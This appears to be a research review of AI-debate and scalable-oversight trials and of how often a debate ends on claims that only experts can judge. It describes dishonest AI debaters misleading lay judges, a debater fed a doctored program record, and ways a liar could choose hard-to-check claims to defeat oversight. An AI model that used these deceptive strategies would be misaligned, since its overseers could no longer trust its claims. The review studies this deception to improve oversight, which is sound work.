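In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the whole story from the judge. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, alternated between debating and judging. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the debaters and chose when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round.

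Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for an answer randomly chosen to be right or wrong. Judges in the debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average. This supports the idea that opponents can guide a judge to the part that matters, at least when that part is a passage of text.

In one debate that the researchers chose as an example, the question was why a Russian spy sold small arms to some Cubans. The dishonest debater said the spy wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted him saying that he favoured disturbances near the United States. The honest debater said the spy wanted the Cubans as scapegoats. After the opening statements, the judge gave the honest answer a 30% chance. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which the spy leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car and another in which someone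 finds it there, and the judge's estimate rose to 99%. In a consultancy on the same question, a dishonest adviser persuaded the judge of the wrong answer.

In consultancies, human advisers quoted more text per round than the two debaters in a debate did together, but dishonest advisers still misled the judge 40% of the time. A quotation can be genuine even when the rest of the story does not support the adviser's reading of it. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can supply that evidence.

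Michael and colleagues offer several reasons why their debates helped when earlier ones had not. The judge couldn't read the story, could ask questions, and could prolong the debate until a weak claim came under attack. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage over consultancy weakens once the judge can see the passage, so some of the benefit seems to come from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better.

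### Why the judges of these debates were wrong

Michael and colleagues read every debate that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded what contributed to it. Their percentages are consistent with a total of 24 debates, so 4% is one debate, and the counts below are based on that total.

| Contributing cause | Share of wrong debates | Debates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 11 |
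| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% | 9 |
| Dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 6 |
| Debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 5 |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4 |
| Faulty question or answer | 13% | 3 |
| Judge gave too much weight to the honest debater's style | 13% | 3 |
| Judge switched sides and stopped at once | 8% | 2 |
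| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | 2 |
| Honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it | 8% | 2 |
| Question depended on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 2 |
| Debate was hard to follow even for an attentive judge | 4% | 1 |
| Answer required large inferences beyond the text | 4% | 1 |

The counts add up to 58, so a typical wrong verdict had two or three causes. Most causes were ordinary lapses in which the judge overlooked something, stopped too soon or misread the question, or the honest debater left a useful passage unquoted. Requiring at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind would have prevented some of these mistakes.

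The last three rows describe debates that even a careful judge might have gotten wrong. Some debates may appear in more than one of these rows, so together they cover at most 4 of the 154 debates, or about 3%. A specialist would probably have had the same trouble, since there was no specialist knowledge to apply.

Faulty questions may have caused more of the errors than the table shows. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings of the answers to estimate that even someone who knew the story would agree with the official answer only about 92.5% of the time. At that rate, about 12 of the 154 debates would have ended in an error whatever the judge did, but the team attributed only three errors to a faulty question or answer. The debaters may have worked out which answer the question writer wanted even when they disagreed with it.

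Judges were also overconfident. When they reported at least 95% confidence at the end of a debate, they were right 88% of the time. In the physics trials, judges often needed to be 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest debater. People may struggle to be that reliable even when the evidence is a quotation in plain English.

The team did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. A debater who suspected a mistake could look for a contradicting passage to quote, whereas the physics debaters had no text containing the answer.

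### The same task with AI debaters

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, as a debater. It quoted much less than the humans and often repeated itself. Judges did about equally well with debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with a newer version of GPT-4. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments, and another copy chose the most persuasive. A program marked each quotation that matched the story exactly.

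Twenty-one judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate test without any transcript, people were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. In a test with AI judges, accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote, lower when they could quote and argue, and lowest when they could only argue. Without quotations, a dishonest debater can invent a different story, and the judge has no way to find out.

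Khan and colleagues also analysed the judges' wrong verdicts. The percentages they report for debate are consistent with a total of 57 wrong verdicts. The honest debater had chosen quotations badly in 67% of these, or about 38. The judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25%, or about 14.

In about 15 of the 57, the cause was that quotations could not easily demonstrate the right answer, which matters more for argument trees. In about eight, the answer required large inferences beyond the text. As with Ought's avant-garde film, a reader of the whole text could have seen what a few quotations could not convey. These claims were hard for the judge to check against the source, but judging them did not require an expert.

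When Khan and colleagues combined several judges' answers to the same question, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They did not determine whether this mainly corrected the judges' own mistakes or made up for weak arguments in particular debates.

### What the hidden stories leave out

Both trials that hid the story from the judge used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. These readers were not specialists, so this ruled out questions that only an expert could answer. The debaters had an advantage because they could see the story, and most of that advantage would have disappeared if the judge had read all of it.

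The success of these debates therefore can't show that claims only experts can judge are rare in science or medicine. Khan and colleagues say that their results hold only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence, and that future models may know things that are hard to cite or check. Michael and colleagues share Barnes and Christiano's concern about expert intuition. Carro and colleagues report that in trials without a hidden text, where the debaters' advantage is skill, debate has not consistently done better than letting judges answer directly.

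These trials tell us more about how often judges make mistakes when no expertise is needed than about how often arguments end in claims only specialists can judge. In the two hidden-story trials, between 12% and 16% of the verdicts were wrong, even though the judges were experienced or carefully selected and the debaters could quote the answer. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial in which 369 lay judges assessed debates about detective stories they had not read. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, although many of the debates were deliberately slanted. So if lay judges got one physics debate in seven wrong, that alone would not show that any of those debates had ended in a claim only a physicist could judge.

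## Trials with lay judges on code, science and exam questions

A lay judge can check a quotation from a short story, but may not know what a computer program does even with all of it on the screen. Several trials gave lay judges this kind of problem, with questions about code, law, surgery, an invented language, COVID-19 and little-known technologies. The trials mainly measured how often the judges were right, but two groups of researchers also looked at how judges decided.

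### Non-programmers and a search box

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024) describes two pilots at New York University. For each question, the judge saw a function (a short piece of code that turns an input into an output), an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the correct output. The five judges had no programming experience, but they had worked on the trials by Khan and colleagues and knew how debates worked. They could search the web with Bing.

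| | Pilot 1 | Pilot 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Difficulty of the questions | Easier | Harder |
| AI model | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Right verdicts in debates | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right verdicts in consultancies | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average searches per debate | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Average searches per consultancy | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Ten sessions are too few to rank the two procedures. A judge who gets 8 out of 10 right could have a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

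In the first pilot, both wrong verdicts concerned the same function. Given the numbers 8 and 3, it writes down the remainder after dividing by 3, subtracts 3, and repeats until nothing is left. The remainders of 8, 5 and 2 are all 2, so the output is 222. The false answer was 22, which is 8 written in base 3. The function looks like a standard program for converting numbers to another base, but it subtracts where that program divides. A judge who searched for base conversion would have found support for the wrong answer, but one who looked up the symbol "-=" could have worked out the right answer with simple arithmetic, without being a programmer.

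One judge solved a problem step by step and was fairly confident in the result. Others looked for signs that a debater was unreliable. One debater said that even numbers were more likely to be palindromes and then called that claim incorrect. A consultant said that 14 is less than 5. Another defended a false answer by appealing to the code's "metaphorical" meaning, and the judge noticed that it never offered solid evidence.

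In the second pilot, a judge who was not very confident believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. The consultant listed the program's intermediate values as 0, 1, infinity and 2. The last value was the correct answer, but running the program gives 4 in place of infinity, so the judge reached the right verdict partly by trusting a wrong claim.

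These reasons are the closest thing in the pilots to a record of what decided each verdict. Most concern the debater's behaviour and would have made sense to someone who had never seen the code. They are also an unreliable guide to which answer was correct, because many debaters arguing for correct answers contradicted themselves too.

### Why the pilots did not test debate

The team's worry about the lack of searching extended beyond these pilots. Without outside information, a dishonest debater could invent its own rules for Python, the programming language of the questions, and apply them consistently. For example, Python's "+" joins two pieces of text, so "2" + "2" gives "22". A debater could insist that "+" always adds numbers, so the result is 4, and build the rest of the argument on that rule. The judge would find no contradiction, and the rule would match what most people expect "+"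 to mean.

The honest debater would state a different rule, and the judge would have two consistent stories to choose from. The claim is source-checkable, because Python's documentation would settle it, but only for a judge who knows what to look up. The judges' searches were typically poor. Several times, a judge searched only for the name of a variable, which the programmer made up and which has no meaning outside the program. A reader of the write-up suggested that judges could ask both debaters what to search for.

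The team hoped that specific searches would decide the debates. It also needed debaters that could exploit the judges' ignorance, and used consultancy to test for this. If a dishonest consultant can fool the judge, there is a gap in skill for debate to overcome. In the second pilot, dishonest consultants argued so poorly that they seem to have helped the judges, who gave the correct answer an average probability of about 66% when the consultant argued for it and 88% when the consultant argued against it.

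GPT-4 Turbo argued vaguely and ignored requests to discuss the values of particular variables. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the team removed those hints. On easy questions it sometimes switched sides and argued for the truth. The team gave the dishonest debater a doctored record of the program running, but the debater still made obvious mistakes. It was more willing to defend wrong answers to harder questions, but the honest debaters also made more mistakes on those.

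The write-up therefore called the setting invalid and did not count the result against debate. For the same reason, the judges' success in 35 of 40 sessions is little evidence that a non-programmer could judge a claim chosen by a skilled liar. It mostly shows that the models of early 2024 were bad at defending false claims about code.

### Knowing when to copy the assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) proposed testing oversight on tasks that specialists can do but unaided laypeople and current AI models cannot. In their trial, people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long texts they had limited time to read. With the assistant, people did substantially better than they did alone, and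 better than the assistant alone.

This result is encouraging, but people could have achieved it without judging any of the assistant's claims. Someone who knows the answers to 30% of the questions and guesses the rest from four options will get about 48% right. If the assistant gets 70% right, including 70% of the questions the person does not know, the person will get 79% right by answering what they know and copying the assistant on everything else.

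Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found signs of this strategy. On the exam questions, people sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the trial, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had produced the improvement, we might expect longer conversations to lead to right answers more often. However, people probably also ask more about questions they find difficult, so the pattern does not prove that questioning was useless. The reading questions showed no such pattern.

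### Law, surgery and an invented language

Recchia and colleagues then ran a trial with questions whose answers people would rarely know already. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The assistant, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew it was usually but not always right, and they were not allowed to use outside sources. Half of the participants first read arguments by the assistant for both answers. The median time per question was about seven minutes.

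The participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, still below the assistant's 75%. Those who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%. Reading both arguments had no significant effect on the overall improvement, though it seemed to help on the questions the assistant got wrong.

The questions the assistant originally got wrong are the most informative, because participants could not get them right by copying its answer. Each of 192 participants had one such question, and 72 of them (about 38%) answered it correctly. On the questions the assistant had got right, participants' accuracy works out at about 82%. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations and the participants' notes to find out what had happened.

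| What happened in the conversation | Cases |
|---|---:|
| The participant drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both | 40 |
| The assistant now argued for the right answer without clearly contradicting itself | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The participant used an outside source | 1 |
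| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |

Skilful questioning therefore helped in at most 40 of the 192 cases, or about a fifth. Even in these, the participant may not have settled a claim about law or surgery, because when a question has only two answers, doubting one is enough to choose the other. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent liar or a consistently mistaken model.

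The analysis covers only the successes. In the other 120 cases, the participant ended up with the assistant's original wrong answer. Some of these participants may have met a claim they couldn't judge, while others may have trusted the assistant without asking much. The accuracy figures don't separate these two groups.

### Twenty minutes of research

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants more time and let them search the web. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each on the same four subjects. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had suggested.

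The suggestions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Among the first 67 participants, those with suggestions did slightly worse than those without. Specialists who reviewed the suggestions thought only about 40% were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction.

Some of the questions contain claims that a layperson can easily check. One is which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" is better. The translations differ only in whether they use the word *klaku* or *krixa*, so a layperson can nearly settle the question with a Lojban dictionary. Other questions describe a patient or a legal dispute, and a reader who looks up a medical term or a legal rule may still not know how it applies to the case.

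Researching GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the answer's claims. Argument trees have the same problem. If a wrong answer rests on five claims and four of them are true, a judge who looks up those four may become more convinced of the answer.

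Results from a small comparison group suggest that a careful person could answer many of the questions. Ten people researched the questions without AI help and averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. But two of the ten got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than anyone who had seen GPT-4's answers. These two may not have been laypeople, since 16 of the 116 participants reported a background in medicine and 10 reported one in law. If they were laypeople, most of the questions did not need an expert, and the average participant's mistakes had other causes.

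Recchia and colleagues also tried something close to an argument tree, using AI systems throughout. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered a question, broke its answer into short factual statements and discarded any that a web search could not verify. Another program searched for evidence on each remaining statement and marked it as supported, unsupported or irrelevant, and Claude used these results to choose a final answer. This method was no more accurate than asking a model directly.

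The filter, which kept only statements that a search could verify, may be part of the reason. A search can confirm what a rule of evidence says, but deciding whether the rule covers what a particular witness said takes legal skill. The program may therefore have dropped the claims that the answer depended on. If so, the leaves of its tree could be checked against sources but did not support the conclusion.

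### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite, so they had more information than the judges as well as more skill. Judges could question them over three rounds, and sessions averaged about 11 minutes.

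The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but with AI models as judges, so the human results apply only to COVID-19.

These figures do not show why judges reached their verdicts. A judge may have understood a study that a debater cited, trusted the debater with more citations, or kept an opinion formed during the pandemic. Each judge wrote a justification for the final verdict, so coding the justifications may show the reason.

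### Ten little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues avoided topics on which people have strong opinions. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror-image molecules, controlled nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Every participant chose a statement, read one debate or took part in one consultancy, and chose again. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers asked participants not to consult outside sources.

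Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate. It went from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 people in the consultancy group, a change small enough to be chance. Since the debate group started ten points lower, the groups ended up only about nine points apart. With 92 people, the margin of error on the final 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, so the score is not clearly better than guessing. If everyone in the debate group had tossed a coin for their second answer, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points on average.

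We can learn more from the people who changed their minds. The counts below are calculated from the percentages reported in Carro et al. and Rahman et al.

| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Ten technologies, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
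| Ten technologies, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In both trials, debate corrected no larger a share of mistaken judges than consultancy did, but it led far fewer judges to abandon a right answer. Unlike a dishonest debater, a dishonest consultant has no opponent to contradict it. A judge can benefit from this contradiction, however, without being able to evaluate either argument. Someone who reads two confident experts contradicting each other may simply keep their first opinion, and if that opinion was right, the result counts as a success for debate.

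The example statements suggest that these topics are not full of claims only experts can judge, despite the final accuracy of 57.6%. Carro and colleagues publish one example pair for each topic, and all ten pairs are about what happened or what somebody reported. One is about whether a European fusion experiment set an energy record or failed to sustain any fusion. Another is about whether the consultancy McKinsey expects thousands of quantum computers by 2030 or only the first one. A web search would probably settle every pair in a few minutes.

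In the published opening of one debate, the honest debater says that Concorde, a supersonic passenger jet, began commercial service in 1976, and that the United States had banned supersonic flights over its territory in 1973. The dishonest debater, writing at the same time, says that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft for commercial use, and that you can't ban something that doesn't exist. An encyclopaedia would settle whether Concorde carried passengers, but the rules barred judges from consulting one, so they had to decide which debater sounded right.

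Some participants may have worked out their answers from a view on the general topic instead of judging the disputed statement. Carro and colleagues had each debater argue from a general position, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they do not. In another version of the trial, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as people who were asked about the statement they had seen debated. Relying on the general position could explain this, but the samples are too small to be sure, and neither group was clearly better than chance.

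Judges' confidence was a somewhat useful guide to their accuracy. Carro and colleagues pooled the judgements people made straight after reading a debate and before any discussion. About 61% were right. Among the 28% of judgements made with at least 85% reported confidence, 75% were right. Combining judges also helped. When the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% afterwards. Live discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before people talked to one another and 62% afterwards.

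Carro and colleagues did not have specialists check their statements or judge the same debates under the same rules. A physicist who could not look anything up might also have hesitated over what McKinsey had predicted.

### AI models as judges

Researchers often use a weaker AI model in place of the lay judge, because it is cheap and can judge thousands of debates. It is a poor stand-in for measuring how much laypeople can judge, because it may be able to answer correctly without the debate. On the technology questions, GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time before it saw a debate, whereas people were right about half the time.

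According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found that debate without a hidden text could lower an AI judge's accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On code and logic tasks where the critic had no such advantage, debate made little difference. This matches the New York pilots, where honest debaters began to make mistakes as the questions got harder.

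Kenton and colleagues also tested a version in which the AI adviser chooses which answer to defend. Recchia and colleagues report that adding an opponent to this version gave AI judges no consistent overall advantage. The opponent helped when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer and hurt when the adviser had chosen the right one. In Recchia's study, an opponent also helped human participants on questions the assistant had got wrong, but did not hurt them comparably on the others.

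Carro and colleagues' results with AI judges were mixed. After reading a debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model from Google, fell from 72% to 48%.

Gemma scored 48% on scientific questions, but much of its apparent ignorance of science was a bias toward whichever argument came first. Carro and colleagues showed it every debate in both orders. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% of the time when it came second.

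## Estimating how common expert-only claims are

None of these trials gave laypeople and specialists the same leaf claims to judge, so we can't use their accuracy figures to estimate what share of leaves are expert-only. No other study appears to have sorted leaf claims by who can settle them. The existing figures are all proxies for that share, such as how often people get whole questions wrong or how often specialists disagree, but we can often work out whether a proxy is too high or too low.

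The closest attempt at such sorting is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba re-examined Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions used to test AI models. With help from outside specialists and AI models, they confirmed 668 questions as they stood and repaired another 1,143. The other 689, or about 28%, remained uncertain, and each is labelled with the kind of expertise that would resolve it.

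This 28% is not an estimate of the expert-only share. A question could remain uncertain because it relied on an unusual assumption, specialists disagreed, or the team lacked the right specialist, and only the last reason suggests that the question was expert-only. The 1,811 questions the team resolved may include many that no layperson could have settled. The 28% is also a share of whole exam questions rather than leaves, and one question may depend on dozens of leaves.

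### Gaps on whole questions

Suppose specialists answer every question in a two-option set correctly, while laypeople who have researched the questions get 73% right, about the score of the freelancers who researched law, surgery and Lojban. If the laypeople guess whenever they are stuck and are otherwise right, the 27% they get wrong is half of their guesses, so they must be stuck on 54% of the questions.

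The share of leaves that only experts can judge could be much lower than 54%, because one such leaf can leave a layperson stuck. If each question rests on ten independent leaves, a share of 7.5% would produce the same score, and with 30 leaves, 2.6% would. Laypeople may also fail because they don't know how to break a question down, a step debaters would do for them. Gaps between experts and laypeople on whole questions therefore tend to overstate the share.

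There is a smaller error in the other direction, because people can reach the right answer without being able to judge the claims behind it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 AI-written solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a genuine error. A lay judge can also reach the right answer by a lucky guess while misjudging some of the leaves.

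Specialists don't always know the answers either. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to answer 319 medical exam questions, most of them chosen because GPT-4 had got them wrong. The clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, but individual clinicians chose the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 questions, neither of the two clinicians who answered chose the official answer. A layperson's failure on those questions would not show that they were expert-only.

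### Sentences that specialists have marked

*FindTheFlaws* also contains specialists' verdicts on single sentences, which are much closer to leaf claims in size. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 452 arguments for opposite answers to 113 questions. Two specialists, or three in law, reviewed every sentence and noted any that seemed illogical, untrue or misleading.

| Subject | Sentences | No specialist objected | Only one objected | At least two objected |
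|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contract law | 268 | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| Law of evidence | 254 | 41% | 23% | 36% |
| Lojban | 1,938 | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| Surgery | 2,383 | 55% | 20% | 25% |

If we treat a lone objection as a sign that specialists can't settle a sentence, they settled about 82% of the sentences overall. The expert-only share can't be higher than that, but the limit is too high to be very useful. The share of flawed sentences is no better as an estimate, because a layperson could notice that a sentence is illogical or look up a Lojban word in a dictionary, and only a surgeon may be able to confirm a true sentence about surgery.

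The specialists' own error rate is more informative. Recchia and colleagues had other experts judge some of the sentences that the original reviewers had agreed on. A single expert matched the agreed label 90% of the time in law and 92% in Lojban, and a majority of three clinicians matched it 91% of the time in surgery. If lay judges also scored 90%, it would be a mistake to attribute their errors to a lack of expertise.

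Testing laypeople on another part of *FindTheFlaws* would overstate the share of expert-only claims. Specialists, most of them with PhDs, edited false solutions to difficult science questions so that the errors would fool a non-expert with internet search and a calculator. Laypeople's results would show how they cope with claims chosen to defeat them, as in a debate against a skilled liar. Errors in ordinary arguments should be easier to find.

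### Students and psychologists

*How to evaluate an argument like a scientist* (Jarrett, 2016) describes an experiment by Sarah von der Mühlen and colleagues that compared 20 first-year psychology students with 20 psychologists (advanced doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers). Both groups judged arguments in two passages of about 400 words each about smoking and addiction. The psychologists spotted nearly 80% of the weak arguments, and the students spotted 60%.

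An estimate that about a fifth of the weak arguments were expert-only is probably too high for these passages. The task required no prior knowledge, and the weak arguments had faults such as circular reasoning and contradictions. The psychologists took longer and were more likely to follow the instruction to judge an argument by its internal consistency, doing so over 40% of the time, compared with about 12% for the students. A careful layperson might therefore have closed much of the gap.

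The estimate could understate the share of expert-only claims elsewhere, because first-year psychology students have some training in the field and neither group had to judge a claim that depended on specialist facts.

### Trees written for trained graders

The largest published set of trees comes from *PaperBench* (2025), in which Starace, Jaffe and colleagues asked AI agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. For each paper, the team worked with one of its original researchers to write a tree of requirements. They kept splitting the requirements until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves, or about 416 each, and grading a single attempt can take an expert tens of hours.

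The researchers stopped splitting claims at a level that suits experts, so counting all these leaves as expert-only would greatly overstate the share. One leaf requires the recorded scores to show that removing a certain component lowers the average for every model and dataset. Someone who has never trained a model could check this by comparing two sets of numbers, if they knew where to find them. But a non-programmer would struggle to judge the leaves about whether a piece of code correctly implements a method.

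Looking only at the leaves also misses some of the expertise the trees require. Each tree assumes that a requirement is met if all the requirements beneath it are met, and one of the paper's original researchers helped ensure this. A dishonest debater could dispute this assumption, and the judge would then have to decide whether a few hundred small results amount to reproducing the paper.

Splitting the trees further might make more leaves suitable for laypeople, but it would be expensive. Each tree already took several weeks to write.

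### Exam answers that reviewers did not check

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did not expect reviewers of questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. They later estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The estimate rose to 25% if one reviewer's dissent was enough to count as disagreement.

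Outside checks also found many errors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse checked the biology and chemistry answers against published literature and found about 29% incorrect or misleading. Yeadon and colleagues found that the reference answers to 16 of 99 physics questions were wrong or physically impossible.

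These percentages show only that specialists in a hurry let many wrong answers through, so they are not estimates of the expert-only share. Nobody gave the same questions to laypeople, who might have found some of the errors by checking the literature that FutureHouse used. The question writers also tried to make the questions as hard as possible for AI models, so error rates on ordinary specialist questions are probably lower.

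An estimate of the expert-only share means little without a time limit, because the share can rise and then fall as people get more time. With an hour instead of a minute, specialists might settle many more claims while laypeople are still learning the vocabulary. Laypeople can catch up if they have years to learn.

### How far specialists agree

Even experts who see the same material can disagree about which claims they can settle. *HERA* (2026), which assesses an AI agent that takes measurements on quantum devices, had two experts grade the same 212 items. The first judged 24 unverifiable and the second 51, but only 8 items were on both lists. The first expert marked 32 of the second's 51 as correct. The share of items that specialists could not settle was therefore 11% or 24%, depending on the expert, and 4% if both had to agree.

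*NewsBench* (2026) reports that domain experts who checked claims in AI-written news had an agreement score of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement came from how strictly they applied the standard for accuracy. For example, two doctors may both know how well a drug works but disagree about whether "the drug prevents strokes" is accurate enough. Without an agreed standard, a study would count such claims as ones specialists can't settle, and would understate the share of expert-only claims.

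Missing sources can also prevent experts from judging a claim. For *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts each checked five medical claims against a supplied set of research paper abstracts. In 20 of the 25 verdicts, the expert found no relevant abstract and so could not verify the claim. A specialist with access to a full library might have settled some of these claims.

The choice of specialist matters too. In *SFBench* (2026), specialists wrote claims to test whether AI systems can judge what is scientifically feasible. They tended to write about their own narrow expertise, so another specialist in the same sub-field might not have been able to judge the claims confidently. The researchers then asked for claims that such a colleague could reasonably assess. This restriction makes it easier to find specialists for a study, but it leaves out the claims laypeople are least likely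 to be able to judge.

Specialists can also agree that an argument fails without agreeing on where it fails. Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators mark the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. A debate that ends on one leaf depends on finding the faulty step.

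### Why a small share can matter

If 2% of leaves are expert-only and an answer needs 30 independent leaves, the chance of meeting at least one expert-only leaf is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

The table gives the chance for other shares and sizes of argument.

| Expert-only share | 10 leaves | 30 leaves | 100 leaves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
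| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

To keep 90% of 30-leaf arguments free of expert-only leaves, the share would have to be below about 0.35%.

These figures assume that expert-only leaves are spread evenly across trees, but the leaves may be concentrated in a few subjects. If they all fall in a tenth of the trees and make up 20% of the leaves there, the overall share is still 2%. But then only about 10% of trees have an expert-only leaf, compared with 45% if they are spread evenly.

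How often a debate ends on an expert-only claim also depends on who chooses the leaf. Suppose 2 of a tree's 30 leaves are expert-only. If a judge checks one leaf at random, it will be expert-only 7% of the time. A debater who chooses where to dispute can end on an expert-only leaf 100% of the time. If a coin toss decides which debater chooses, and the dishonest debater always picks an expert-only leaf while the honest one always avoids them, the rate is 50%.

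Making one of the two leaves easier to judge would not help against a dishonest debater who can choose freely, because that debater would use the other one. An honest debater can't always avoid expert-only leaves, and has to attack one if it is the only false claim in the opponent's tree.

### Putting the same leaves to three groups

To measure the share directly, researchers could sample questions from several fields and have specialists build an argument tree for each. Three groups would judge the same leaves: laypeople without tools, other laypeople with sources and more time, and specialists who had not worked on the trees. The specialists would have the same sources and time as the second group.

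| Laypeople without tools | Laypeople with sources and time | Specialists | Kind of leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Common knowledge |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Source-checkable |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Expert-only |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong or divided | Not settled by anyone |

The people building the trees should keep splitting claims until they think a layperson could judge each leaf. If they stop when another specialist would be satisfied, as the PaperBench researchers did, the estimated share of expert-only leaves will be too high. Researchers could send any leaf that turns out to be expert-only back for further splitting and report the share after each round.

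Each leaf would need a true and a false version, because a judge who accepts everything would be right about every leaf in an honest tree. Each judge would see only one version of a given leaf. The false versions could include both ordinary mistakes and errors written to fool a layperson, with results reported separately for each kind.

Judges should not know which answer a leaf supports. Yeadon and colleagues had seven AI models look for errors in physics solutions with wrong answers. The share of solutions the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower when they were told the wrong answer was correct than when they were given the true answer. People may not be swayed as much, but a layperson who thinks the conclusion is right could well accept a weak step towards it.

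Several people have to judge each leaf, because a guess is right half of the time. The researchers then need a rule for how many of them must be right before the leaf counts as settled. Suppose the true expert-only share is 5%, specialists settle every leaf, and laypeople guess on the expert-only leaves but are each right 95% of the time on the rest. If at least 9 of 10 laypeople have to be right, their occasional mistakes on the other leaves will raise the estimate to about 13%. If 8 of 10 is enough, the estimate is about 6%. The researchers should fix this rule before they see the results. The HERA researchers did something similar by sealing two predictions with a digital fingerprint before the second expert received the claims.

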